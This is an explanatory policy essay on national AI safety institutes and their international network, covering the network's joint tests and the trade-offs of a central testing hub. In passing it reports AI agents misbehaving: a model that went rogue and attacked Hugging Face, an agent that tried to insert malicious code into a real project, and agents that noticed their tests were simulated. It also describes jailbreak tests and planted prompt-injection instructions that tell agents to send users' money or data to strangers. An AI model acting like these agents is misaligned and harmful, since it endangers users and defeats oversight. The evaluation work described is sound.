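# National AI safety institutes as a global coordination hub, and the role of the United States

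## What are national AI safety institutes, and what would a global hub have to do?

An AI safety institute is a government-backed body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks. Its core work is evaluation, which means giving a model tasks under controlled conditions to find out whether it can help someone plan, for example, a cyberattack or a biological weapon, whether users can persuade it to ignore its safeguards, and whether it deceives its overseers. Britain and the United States both announced institutes in November 2023. About a dozen governments now have one or plan one, though some use "security" or "standards" in the name instead of "safety".

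The case for coordinating the institutes starts from the fact that each answers to a single government, while a handful of companies, most of them American, build the frontier models (the most capable at a given time) and sell them across much of the world. If eleven governments test the same model with eleven methods, they duplicate work and may get results that nobody can compare. If only one of them tests it, the other ten have to rely on its findings. A "global hub" is one proposed solution. The institutes can do rather less than their name suggests, and whether a hub could work, and whether the United States could be at its centre, depends on what they are able to do.

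### Bletchley and Seoul

National AI safety institutes follow a British model. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) traces it to a task force on AI models that the UK government announced in April 2023. The government renamed the task force in September and turned it into the AI Safety Institute (since 2025 the AI Security Institute, or UK AISI) at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November.

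The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) explains why the institute was created. Developers already tested their own models, but they had no common standard, and nobody outside could verify the results. Some tests also required national security knowledge that only governments hold. Competition law and concerns about intellectual property limited what companies could tell one another, so an official body might serve as a go-between. The institute would evaluate models, do basic safety research and help governments, companies and academics share information voluntarily. It would not regulate, declare any system "safe" or be responsible for decisions to release one.

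On the summit's second day, ten countries and the EU met a group of developers that included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. According to the chair's summary, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), they agreed that models need testing both before release (called pre-deployment testing when an outside body does it) and after. They also outlined a division of labour in which each government would arrange outside evaluation of the frontier models developed in its own country and plan to share the results with other countries where the model would be used, "where sharing can be done safely, securely and appropriately". Because most leading developers are American, this gave the United States the largest share of the testing from the start, at least on paper.

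In the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* (2023), Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, promised that the institute would "act as a global hub on AI safety". He seems to have meant a place where talent and research gather, which is much weaker than a body through which other countries do their testing or make their decisions. People have confused the two senses of "hub" ever since.

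The plan to link the institutes came six months later, at the AI summit in Seoul. On 21 May 2024, the same ten countries and the EU adopted the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), in which they declared a "shared ambition to develop an international network". They wrote that they intended to promote international standards and that their cooperation "may include" exchanging or jointly building evaluations, sharing information about models, and monitoring harms and incidents. The statement does not oblige them to do any of this. The resulting network began later that year as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes.

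China was not among the eleven. Araujo and colleagues mention a Chinese AI Safety Network but found little government involvement in it in 2024. Chinese industry was more involved in the process than the Chinese government. The sixteen companies that made safety commitments at Seoul included at least one from China, according to the UK government's *Global leaders agree to launch first international network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024).

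### How the institutes compare

Araujo and colleagues describe the British, American and Japanese institutes as a "first wave" with technical staff, a mandate limited to the safety of advanced AI, and no regulatory powers. The three still do different work. In late 2024, only the UK had published substantial evaluations. The US had detailed plans, and Japan had announced that it would do no research and development of its own and would use what its partners produced. Some members would therefore depend on others whatever structure the Network adopted.

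Funding varies widely between institutes and does not follow where the AI industry is located. DSIT (2025), the British science ministry, budgeted £66 million for UK AISI in 2025/26, then £60 million a year until 2029/30. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) added £120 million without specifying a period. The AI Security Institute reports having over 100 technical staff.

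The American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the standards agency NIST. It received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* (2026). That is about one-eighth of the British budget, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026). Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* (2026) gives a ratio closer to one-sixth, because it counts half of a $10 million loan that CAISI can spend over two years.

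Germany is the latest to join. Wählisch (2026), in *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries*, reports that Germany's National Security Council decided in June 2026 to create an institute. Four cities are competing to host it, and its mandate is still open. A dash in the table means that the source in the last column does not give that detail. The figures for the EU, Singapore and Canada are from 2024 or earlier and may be outdated, given how new these bodies are.

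| Institute | Parent body | Money and staff | Legal powers over developers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | £60m a year from 2026/27, plus £120m; over 100 technical staff | None | DSIT; HM Treasury; AI Security Institute |
| CAISI, United States (renamed CAISSI in autumn 2026) | NIST, in the Department of Commerce | $10m a year, plus a loan; under a third of UK AISI's staff | None | FedScoop; Transformer |
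| EU AI Office | European Commission | €46.5m to set up | Regulator, with means of enforcement | Araujo and colleagues |
| Japan | Information-technology Promotion Agency, under the economy ministry | Unclear in 2024 | None | Araujo and colleagues |
| Singapore | Digital Trust Centre, an existing body with a new role | $37m to set up, in 2022 | Unclear in 2024 | Araujo and colleagues |
| Canada | – | C$50m | Unclear in 2024 | Araujo and colleagues |
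| France | – | Unclear in 2024 | Unclear in 2024 | Araujo and colleagues |
| South Korea, Australia, India | – | – | – | Wählisch |
| Germany (planned) | – | – | Undecided | Wählisch |

### Testing by permission

The column on legal powers matters most for a would-be hub. The EU AI Office enforces a law, while the British and American institutes need developers' permission to examine unreleased models, and their findings aren't binding. CAISI's evaluators may know more about a model than anyone else in Washington, but Transformer points out that no law requires developers or the rest of the federal government to listen to them.

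As a result, Wählisch writes, an institute can discover a dangerous capability and still be unable to make the company strengthen its safeguards, delay the release or hand the model over for another round of testing. The institute also has a reason to avoid harsh public criticism, which might lose it access to the next model. The company can cite "government testing" in its documents without disclosing what the testers found or whether they thought the company's response was adequate.

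Araujo and colleagues suggest, however, that being part of government has probably helped institutes negotiate access, since companies that refuse a request may face a law later. Voluntary testing has also found vulnerabilities. UK AISI advertises "priority access to top models", and Transformer notes that OpenAI's published documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for its Mythos and Fable models each list several that UK AISI found. Neither company's documentation lists any from CAISI. These findings show that consent is enough for good technical work. But the companies were willing to cooperate and chose to publish the results, so the findings are poor evidence of what would happen if an institute thought a release was dangerous and the developer disagreed.

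### Six jobs

This section divides coordination into six jobs, because a body can be excellent at one and have no means of doing another.

1. Sharing methods. Institutes exchange test questions, software and scoring rules. UK AISI, for instance, has released its testing framework, Inspect, as open-source software. This takes expertise and no legal authority, although a government will keep some weapons-related tests to itself.
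2. Sharing test results. One institute tells the others what it found in a particular model. No new law is necessary, but permission is. An institute that sees a model by consent has presumably promised the developer some confidentiality.
3. Gaining early access to models. Developers can grant this voluntarily, and several do. Only legal authority can guarantee it, and it is the reluctant developer that one would most want to test.
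4. Agreeing standards. A standard is an agreed written method or requirement. Experts can write one with no powers whatever; it takes a law or a contract to make anyone follow it.
5. Warning of incidents. Judging an incident and circulating a warning takes expertise and a list of contacts. Hearing of the incident in the first place is harder without a duty to report. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had gone rogue and attacked Hugging Face, a company that provides open-source AI tools. UK AISI made a disclosure of its own about agents it was testing that month, one of which had tried to get malicious code into a real software project. Both accounts came from the organisation responsible.
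6. Checking commitments. At Seoul the sixteen companies undertook to take input from governments and institutes when setting the thresholds at which they would consider a risk unmanageable. To find out whether a firm has kept such a promise, an outsider needs its internal records and answers from its staff, including when the firm would rather not give them. That takes legal authority, or at least a contract with penalties.

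The Seoul statement covers four of the six functions on this list: methods, information about models, standards and incidents. It leaves out early access and the checking of commitments, the two that require more than consent. I suspect the omissions were deliberate, since the governments listed what their institutes could do without new laws.

### Hubs, meshes and three kinds of centre

Suppose the Japanese institute discovers a phrase that disables the safeguards on a widely sold model. In a hub-and-spoke structure, it tells one central body, which checks the finding and passes it to everyone else. In a mesh, it tells the other institutes directly. With eleven members, one of them acting as the hub, a hub-and-spoke structure needs ten links, while a full mesh needs one for every pair, or 55 (11 × 10 ÷ 2). The hub is cheaper to run, but the warning may stop there if the hub is slow, short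 of money or in a dispute with a member. In a mesh, the warning can still reach members through other institutes, though an institute with few partners may hear late.

The early links between institutes were direct partnerships that did not run through a common centre, and many institutes had no link with each other. UK AISI began with partnerships with the United States and Singapore. According to the Atlantic Council, the EU and the United States announced in April 2024 that the AI Office and the American institute would work together on evaluation tools.

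People who call for a hub can mean three different things. The quickest to arrange is for one national institute, most plausibly the British or the American one, to take on the role for everyone. It would bring laboratories, staff and existing relationships with developers. But it would still answer to one government, and a new administration can rewrite its purpose, as happened in Washington in 2025. Any legal powers it acquired would come from its own country's law.

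A small secretariat serving all the members would be more neutral and much weaker. It could keep the shared test library, arrange joint exercises and forward incident warnings, while the national institutes did the testing. UK AISI set a modest precedent when it provided the secretariat for the chair of an international scientific report on AI risks that the Bletchley countries had agreed to produce. A secretariat suits jobs that depend on expertise, but it could not force a developer to give it access.

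States could create a new treaty body with the right to see models before release or inspect a company's records, and they could bind themselves to act on its findings. They would first have to negotiate and ratify the treaty, and the United States, which has the most developers, would have to accept inspections of its own companies. Without the United States, the body would have no direct authority over most of the firms it was meant to inspect.

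## What has the international network of institutes achieved?

The network that the Seoul signatories had proposed met for the first time in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November 2024. NIST's fact sheet on the launch (2024) lists ten founding members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The American institute became the first chair. Membership was the same in July 2026, so India, which has an institute, and Germany, which plans one, were still not members.

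In their mission statement, the members called the Network "a forum that brings together technical expertise from around the world". They agreed to work together on safety research, best practices for testing, and common ways of interpreting test results, and to involve and inform other countries. For the first meeting, they chose three narrower topics: synthetic content (AI-generated images, sound and text), model testing, and risk assessment.

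### The pledges

The members issued a joint statement that risk assessments should be actionable, transparent, comprehensive, multistakeholder, iterative and reproducible. Few people would dispute these six criteria, but they do not specify how much risk is too much.

Governments and foundations committed "more than $11 million" to research on synthetic content, though the total depends on how one counts. The United States offered $3.8 million through its aid agency, USAID, for AI work in the countries it assisted, which included research on synthetic content. Australia promised about $1.4 million a year, and South Korea promised $1.8 million a year for four years. Another $4.25 million came from the Knight Foundation, the Omidyar Network and the AI Safety Fund, which AI developers and philanthropies support. The total is about $11.3 million counting one year of Australian and Korean money,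 or about $16.7 million counting one Australian year and all four Korean years. Most of the money was for research on synthetic content, and NIST lists no pledge for running the Network.

The Network's visible product is a research agenda, a list of questions for others to answer, on the risks of AI-generated content. Australia and Canada led the work, and the Network published the agenda for its July 2025 meeting in Vancouver, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources. The department's account does not cover what the pledged money had paid for by then.

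### One model, three scores

Model testing has produced much more. The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran a pilot in October and November 2024, in time to present it in San Francisco. They tested Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model that anyone can download, on public benchmarks (fixed sets of questions with known answers). They knew that two of the benchmarks were probably too easy for current models, but used them anyway because they wanted to study the process of testing together rather than learn new facts about Llama.

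The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* (2024) reports how American, British and Singaporean teams tested the same model on GSM8K, a set of primary-school maths problems. All three teams showed the model eight worked examples and had it reason step by step, and the American and Singaporean teams used the same examples. The Americans measured 96.4% correct answers, the British 94.8% and the Singaporeans 89.9%. After exchanging code and logs and reading the transcripts together, the teams found that they had set different limits on the length of the model's reasoning and that their software extracted the final answer from its text in different ways. Once they fixed these problems, Singapore's score was 96.2%, so the original gap of about six points between the American and Singaporean scores came from the testing setup and not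 from the model's arithmetic.

SQuAD2.0 was a harder case because no team had made a mistake. This benchmark asks questions about a passage of text, including some that the passage does not answer, to test whether a model will make up an answer. The teams scored it with the F1 measure, which combines the share of the model's answer that is correct with the share of the correct answer that the model included. The British team gave the model basic instructions and got 73.3. The Singaporean team added four examples and got 77.5. The American team got 82.7 after writing detailed instructions, having the model reason before answering, and spending extra time improving the prompt.

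The right score depends on what the tester wants to know. A tester should coax the model, as the Americans did, to find out what it can do at its best, but probably not to find out what an ordinary user will get. A government that received only one of the three scores could not tell which of these it measured. The teams suggested reporting a range of results under different prompts and registering the method before the test begins.

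The third benchmark, MMMLU, covers fourteen languages, and only the American team ran it. Llama did best in English and far worse in Yoruba and Swahili, but the team had written its worked examples in English for every language. The members concluded that they needed native speakers.

### Ten languages

Singapore, Japan and the UK led the next exercise, and the Network presented first results at the Paris AI summit in February 2025. The main strand examined whether a model's safeguards hold outside English, and the UK led a smaller strand on cybersecurity. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) gives the full account of the main strand, which tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2, two models anyone can download, in ten languages: English, Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu.

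The testers assembled about 700 English prompts on privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its instructions). The institutes produced more than 6,000 translations. Singapore ran the prompts in all ten languages, while Japan and Australia reran the Japanese and Mandarin ones on their own systems to see whether the computing environment affected the results. Another AI model marked each answer as acceptable or not. People at the institutes also marked the answers, and the human mark was used where the two disagreed.

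On average, 85.1% of one model's answers were acceptable, compared with 73.7% of the other's; the testers did not disclose which was which. Most languages scored below English, but within about 10 to 15% of it. The models were weakest on jailbreaking prompts. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one model handled only about half of these prompts acceptably. On privacy, however, English did worse than other languages.

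The findings about grading are probably more useful than the scores, since institutes increasingly rely on AI models to grade other models. The AI grader disagreed with human graders on 18.9% of answers in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin, and on more than 5% in six of the ten languages. They disagreed most often because the AI grader had passed an answer that opened with a warning and then gave the harmful information.

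Canada's institute translated the Cantonese prompts for Hong Kong readers but judged the answers by the law and customs that apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. Under those rules, some of the "malicious" requests no longer worked as tests of malicious use. A better grader would not solve this problem, because countries that share the same questions can't all judge the answers by the same standard.

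Vij and colleagues treat the scores as indicative only. They rest on one run per language, two models and a handful of human markers.

### From answers to actions

By July 2025 the members had moved on to testing agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes two strands of this work. Singapore led one on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, which used simulated tools and 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks were openly malicious, such as finding a fake passport. Others were innocent, but a file or web page that the agent opened contained a planted instruction to send the user's money or data to a stranger. In the rest, the user had left out something important, such as which of two people with the same name should receive an email.

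The larger of the two agents passed between 33% and 57% of the tasks, depending on the language, and the smaller one between 14% and 35%. These rates are well below those of the previous exercise, which Seah and colleagues cautiously take as a sign that agents pose greater safety problems than chatbots. The comparison is weaker than it looks because the pass rate reflects incompetence as well as unsafe behaviour. An agent could also fail by refusing an innocent task or, in some cases, by mishandling its tools, and in English about 30% of the innocent tasks went wrong in execution. In at least seven of the English transcripts, the agent seemed to recognise that its surroundings were simulated, which leaves some doubt about how it would act outside a test.

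AI markers did worse at grading agents than at grading plain answers. One of the two AI markers disagreed with human markers on 15% to 36% of tasks and the other on 23% to 41%, usually because the AI was too lenient. For example, if an agent began a malicious task and then paused to ask for clarification, the human markers failed it, but an AI marker might pass it.

The UK led the cybersecurity strand and ran its tests with Australia and the EU AI Office. They gave two other models 40 professional-level hacking puzzles from a benchmark called Cybench and 79 from another, Intercode, with ten attempts at each puzzle. Then they changed one setting at a time. Rewording the agent's instructions or removing one of its tools made no significant difference. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's output more random, lowered one model's performance and left the other's unchanged. Doubling the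 text allowance barely helped, although one model had used up its whole allowance in about 81% of its failed Cybench attempts. The choice of benchmark affected the results far more than any setting did.

Repeating the tests turned out to be essential. One model sometimes solved and sometimes failed 45 of the 79 Intercode puzzles, and the other model did so on 39. A single run would have recorded each of these puzzles as either a success or a failure. Five attempts removed most of the uncertainty that ten did. The main results of the Singapore strand, like those of the previous exercise, come from single runs, so the Network's own evidence is a reason to treat them as approximate.

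Together, the three reports make a real contribution to testing methods, and outside laboratories can use them. They are much weaker evidence of whether the institutes could jointly examine a dangerous new model. For the first two exercises, the members chose models that anyone could download, so they did not need a developer's permission.

### Who does the testing

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) uses the published reports to record what each institute did in each exercise. The report on the pilot names only the three members that led it, so the other seven can have a recorded role in at most two exercises.

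| Institute | Exercises with a recorded role | Led | Ran models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| United Kingdom | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| United States | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Japan | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Australia | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| France | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| South Korea | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| EU AI Office | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Canada | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Kenya | 2 | 0 | 0 |

In practice, Singapore and London have led the joint tests. Kenya, the only African member, marked and analysed Kiswahili answers in the second exercise and wrote ten new fraud tasks for the third, but Singapore ran those tasks and supplied the marking scheme. Adan and colleagues doubt that such a role equips an institute to test a model by itself. Canada's role was much the same, so poverty cannot fully explain Kenya's limited part. The records do not show whether either country wanted to do more, and an official report may well describe the leaders'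 work more fully than everyone else's.

Surprisingly, the United States became less involved with each exercise, even though it chaired the Network throughout. It led the pilot, commented on the cybersecurity analysis in the second exercise, and took no part in the third, although the testers used an American version of Cybench. The Network could evidently run a large exercise without the country that has most of the developers, at least when it did not need those developers' unreleased models. By October 2026, Adan and colleagues had found no fourth exercise.

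### Dropping "safety"

Politics had changed by the time of the second exercise. At the Paris summit in February 2025, the US vice-president, JD Vance, said, "I am not here to talk about AI safety". By June, Britain and the United States had both dropped "safety" from their institutes' names. When the Network's directors met in Vancouver in July, someone proposed that the Network do the same. Some members objected and the proposal failed, according to the head of South Korea's institute (Yoo, 2025, *AI safety institutes remain focused despite politics, South Korean official says*). The members did agree to keep working together despite their diverging national policies.

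At a meeting in San Diego in early December 2025, the institutes renamed their group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the UK became Network Coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* (2025) attributes the new name to "evolving priorities" and the pace of AI development, but does not explain why the word "safety" was dropped.

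One can read this as a retreat. The change came after the two best-known institutes had dropped the word "safety" from their own names, and despite earlier objections. The language around the Network also shifted. In 2024 the members wanted a common understanding of "AI safety risks and mitigations", whereas the British announcement is about measuring capabilities, public trust and the adoption of AI. In San Diego the participants could not agree on whether an evaluation should start from a risk model, a theory of how the thing it measures could lead to harm. This question is basic for a body that once had risk assessment among its first three priorities.

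The other reading is that the members gave up the word "safety" to keep the group together. CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* presents the change as a longer-term commitment to rigorous and comparable measurement. In *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* (2025), a commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh made a political case for narrowing the agenda. He argued that international cooperation needed American support and would win it more easily with a narrower focus. However, he proposed focusing on the security risks of the most advanced models rather than on measurement.

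The Network's work before the renaming partly supports the second reading. Its members had been studying methods all along. Their first joint test, run under the old name, which included "safety", was about primary-school maths and reading comprehension. The Americans have also stayed, and NIST announced the list of agreed practices that followed from San Diego in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026). If the Network lost anything through the renaming, it was probably the effort to reach a common view of which risks matter and how much of them is acceptable. That effort had produced the least of anything on the founding agenda, and the new name gives nobody a reason to return to it.

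### What a coordinator can do

The UK is the network's "coordinator", a more modest title than "chair", and the duties it has described are also modest. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* (2026) lists eight principles that the members agree on, such as stating a test's purpose in advance and reporting uncertainty, and five questions that they have not agreed on. The UK's task for 2026 was to lead the effort to turn these into detailed guidance.

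The coordinating country can call meetings, propose an agenda, keep drafts moving and press members to act. None of the British accounts mentions a power to make a member run a test, hand over its results or follow the guidance. Being coordinator also does not entitle Britain to pass on an unreleased model that a developer has shown to UK AISI alone. Objections from some members were enough to stop the renaming in Vancouver, which suggests that whoever leads the Network has to work by general agreement. Not all of the Network's work goes through Britain. GovInsider's *Singapore introduces three new AI governance initiatives* describes Singapore as co-lead of the work on testing.

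Britain did deliver the guidance. By the time the members met in Seoul in July 2026, their latest known meeting, they had completed their first best-practice document. It covers automated tests that use existing question sets, and its omissions include agents and attempts to break a model's safeguards. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) names independent evaluators as the intended users and says that the members will turn to agents next. Singapore, Canada and France had each written a paper on one of the questions left open in San Diego. Canada's paper argues for openness about methods but for withholding test material on weapons and cyberattacks.

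### Has anyone acted on it?

Neither the report on the pilot nor the British accounts of San Diego and Seoul names a developer that changed a model, or a government that changed a decision, because of the Network's work. Vij and colleagues advise developers chiefly to train and test models in the languages of the countries where they sell them, but do not report that any developer took the advice. The closest thing to uptake is a link to the multilingual report in *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, the leading developers' industry body. Institutes may also have influenced companies in private, but that influence would be hard to credit to the Network, because several institutes deal with developers directly.

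Just before the San Francisco meeting, Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024), in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, recommended that members choose work that was urgent for safety, suited to their skills and better done together. The multilingual tests met the last condition, since few institutes could find native speakers of ten languages on their own. But the three researchers especially wanted agreement on safety frameworks, the policies in which companies set out how they will manage severe risks. The members have instead agreed on how to run and report a certain kind of test. This covers much of the first of the six jobs of coordination, sharing methods, and begins the fourth, agreeing standards. The British accounts of the last two meetings do not mention early access to models, incident warnings or checks on companies' promises.

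France's paper for the Seoul meeting sets a stricter test than any of these. It advises evaluators with limited resources to first ask which decision their work will inform, who will make it, and what result would change the next step. The three joint exercises informed the testers' own decision about how to design the next exercise.

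## What are the arguments for and against a hub-and-spoke structure?

Britain coordinates the Network but can only persuade the other members. Several proposals would go further and put one body at the centre. Supporters argue largely that this would be more efficient, which can be partly checked with simple arithmetic. The objections are largely about what happens when the centre fails or its government changes course.

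### Ten members, five developers

A hub reduces the number of links the Network needs. If each of its ten members needs a confidential two-way link with every other member, that makes 45 links. With one member as the hub, nine are enough. A hub also saves effort on access to unreleased models. If ten institutes each negotiate with five developers, they need 50 arrangements, and each developer has to satisfy ten sets of testers about contracts, security and timing. If one institute tests for everyone, it needs only five arrangements.

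Two centres would take a little more coordination than one. Each would be linked to the other and to the eight remaining members, making 17 links (2 × 8 + 1), and together they would need ten arrangements with developers.

| Structure | Links among ten members | Links left if a centre withdraws (in the mesh, any member) | Access arrangements with five developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full mesh | 45 | 36 | 50 |
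| One hub | 9 | 0 | 5 |
| Two hubs | 17 | 8 | 10 |

Counting links overstates the hub's advantage. The ten members can meet or keep a shared library of tests without 45 separate agreements, and one agreement among all of them would let everyone share directly. Separate links matter for material that a member would show to some partners but not others, such as a reliable way of getting weapons advice out of a model. A hub can reduce the number of separate access arrangements, but only if the other nine members accept its findings and developers let it pass them on.

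### The case for a centre

Most institutes are too small to test everything. In late 2024 the established ones typically had 20 to 30 staff and about $10 million a year, though Britain's had far more money, according to *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS. If a team of that size tries to cover hacking, biology, chemistry and deception, it has only a handful of people for each. CSIS argued that the institutes would save time, staff and money by dividing the research between them.

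*Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) draws a similar lesson from the history of international organisations. When several bodies govern one subject, each has to hire its own experts, and poorer countries struggle to send people to every meeting. A centre can therefore help weaker members as well as strong ones.

Separate bodies can also work against each other. From 1987 the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, encouraged the use of hydrofluorocarbons, which spare the ozone layer but are potent greenhouse gases. Governments took almost three decades to agree on an amendment to deal with this. Cihon and colleagues use the case to show what can happen when no body has authority over a whole field. In AI testing, the more immediate risk is probably "forum shopping", in which a state or company picks the venue that suits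 it. Developers give access voluntarily, so a company that disliked the British institute's criticism could take its next model to a more lenient institute. A single tester would remove that option, though the developer could still refuse all testing.

The need to protect sensitive findings is the strongest argument for a centre. An institute that learns how to strip the safeguards from a popular model has to decide whom to tell, and every extra recipient makes a leak more likely. In 2024 Adan and colleagues, writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), suggested that the Network might one day have a clearing house with secure procedures for exchanging information. They compared it to the Financial Action Task Force, an international anti-money-laundering body that helps national financial intelligence units share information. Such a channel could also save time in an emergency,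 because everyone would know whom to call. The Future Society, another think tank, recommended in *Safer together* (2024) that the institutes agree in advance how to share data, evaluate a model jointly and communicate in a crisis.

A centre that responds quickly may still take years to set up. Nineteen countries needed eight months in 1947 to agree a 26% cut in tariffs. Trade talks that began in 1986, with 125 parties, took 91 months to agree a 38% cut. Cihon and colleagues, who give these figures, warn that negotiations tend to be hard where a few states have much more at stake in a technology than others, or where companies know more about it than governments do. Both are true of AI. The delay would affect a new treaty body far more than a national institute that took on extra work.

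Others argue that the centre should be close to the developers, which in practice means in the United States. *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* (Lee and Hedlin, 2026) reports that American developers released 59 notable models in 2025, while British developers released one. OpenAI's *A Blueprint for a Federal Framework* (2026) says that the US government has a combination of classified intelligence, secure computers, and experts on cyber, chemical, biological and nuclear defence that no private company can replicate. In May 2026 Chris Lehane of OpenAI suggested building a global body by connecting CAISI with other countries' institutes, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026). OpenAI is not neutral on who should do the testing, however, because it would be among the companies tested.

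Britain's record weakens the argument for placing a hub near frontier developers. The UK has almost none of its own, yet *Signals in the Noise* (2026) credits UK AISI with more pre-release access than any other independent body has achieved. Money, skill and trust seem to have mattered more than location. Location may still give governments leverage over companies, however. Adan and colleagues think that companies share information with the American and British governments largely because they are located in those countries and have to reckon with their governments. A secretariat in a neutral country would lack that leverage.

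### When the hub leaves

If the hub in the worked example withdraws, the network loses all nine links and all five access arrangements. The other nine members then have no links to one another and no access to unreleased models. A mesh that loses one member keeps 36 of its 45 links and 45 of its 50 access arrangements.

When one member leaves a ten-member network, a hub-and-spoke structure and a mesh lose the same share of their links on average, provided every member is equally likely to leave. The hub structure has a 90% chance of losing one of its nine links and a 10% chance of losing all nine, which averages 1.8 links, or 20%. A mesh always loses 9 of its 45 links, which is also 20%. The choice therefore depends on how reliable the hub is.

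The Network has already had a mild test of this, since the United States gradually dropped out of the joint exercises while it held the chair. CAISI still hosted the meeting in San Diego, and the third exercise went ahead without the Americans because other members could run the tests themselves. If they had relied on the American institute to run the tests, the third exercise might not have happened. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), an April preprint, overstates the damage when it concludes that American withdrawal from joint testing has made the Network's coordinating role "increasingly nominal".

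The best reply to this objection is to have two centres. If one withdraws, the nine remaining members can still reach one another through the other, and the network needs only 17 links, compared with 45 to connect every pair directly. But the most plausible pair of centres is the British and American institutes, and both depend on the same American developers. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, warn that UK AISI's way of working "has been under threat", and an interruption in 2026 showed that the threat was real. Two centres would therefore protect the exchange of findings much better than access.

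### When the hub's government has its own plans

A hub that stays in place can also cause trouble, because states can use it to coerce others. Farrell and Newman (2019) studied this kind of coercion in *Weaponised interdependence*. International networks tend to develop hubs, and a state with legal authority over a hub can use it in two ways if it also has suitable laws and institutions at home. It can watch what passes through (the "panopticon effect") or cut others off (the "chokepoint effect"). In financial messaging, the United States and its allies together could do both. On the internet, the United States could oblige hub companies to supply information but lacked the institutions to make them disconnect another country.

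A testing hub would fit this pattern. The hub's government could learn from other members' requests which dangers worried them, and it could stop passing on findings or arranging access. Allies could be affected too. Farrell and Newman's opening example is the American sanctions on Iran in 2018, which European allies protested against. Many of the sanctions applied to foreign firms even if they had no presence in the United States.

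Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has proposed an international forum that would include a chokepoint by design. According to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026), the forum would make the technology "available to nations and companies that participate and follow the rules". This would give them a powerful incentive to follow safety rules, but the leading country could use it to press them just as hard on any other subject. Still, Farrell and Newman studied networks that banks and businesses can hardly do without. A country could leave a ten-member testing group much more easily, unless the group was its only way to see new models.

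Even a well-meaning hub will tend to put its own country's priorities first. NIST (2026) wrote in February that CAISI would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the Network. Every government body does something similar, but it is awkward for a hub that decides what all the members test.

The usual remedy is to separate the centre from any single government, and The Future Society compared three ways to organise a secretariat:

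- Members could take turns, as they do in the G7. No country would dominate, but each new host might change the agenda, and the secretariat would lose experience at every handover.
- One country could host it permanently. This would be stable, but other members might see it as biased.
- An international organisation such as the UN or the OECD could host it, with legal immunity and contributions in proportion to each member's GDP. Decisions would probably be slower, frontier risks might get less attention, and developers would find it harder to provide access to their models.

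CSIS also doubted that rotation would produce neutrality, since each country might favour its own interests while in charge. A neutral secretariat is a good solution for work that consists of meetings and documents, but a weaker one for testing, because without laboratories it still depends on the members that have them.

Members without leading AI developers would have little say in a hub run by those that have them. CSIS accepted some inequality, proposing that members who contribute more time, money and expertise should have more influence. This rewards effort but favours rich countries, which can contribute most. Specialisation gives smaller members a stronger position, because a hub has to listen to an institute that knows more than it does about, say, Swahili-language attacks on AI models. However, The Future Society warned that if institutes depend on one another for critical work,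 a political dispute can leave a gap that nobody else can fill.

Dissatisfied members can also organise elsewhere. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) reports that 20 countries and the EU, led by Norway and Finland, issued a joint call for measures to control frontier models. Australia, Canada and Singapore signed it, but Britain, which coordinates the Network, did not.

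Another objection is that the hub's mistakes would affect every member. In the Network's pilot, Singapore's first maths score was about six points too low, and the teams found the fault by comparing their results. If Singapore had been testing for everyone, all ten members would have received the wrong score. A second institute could guard against this by repeating the important tests, which would take ten access arrangements instead of 50. That would catch most faults in software and scoring, but not a mistaken assumption that both institutes shared.

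Cihon and colleagues add that a single centre lets lobbyists focus on one institution, and that a badly designed centre may be worse than none because it blocks better attempts. But scattered institutions are also open to capture, since powerful companies can afford to send people to every forum. The founders can limit the damage from a bad design by giving the body an expiry date or scheduling a renegotiation.

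### What CSIS and IAPS proposed in 2024

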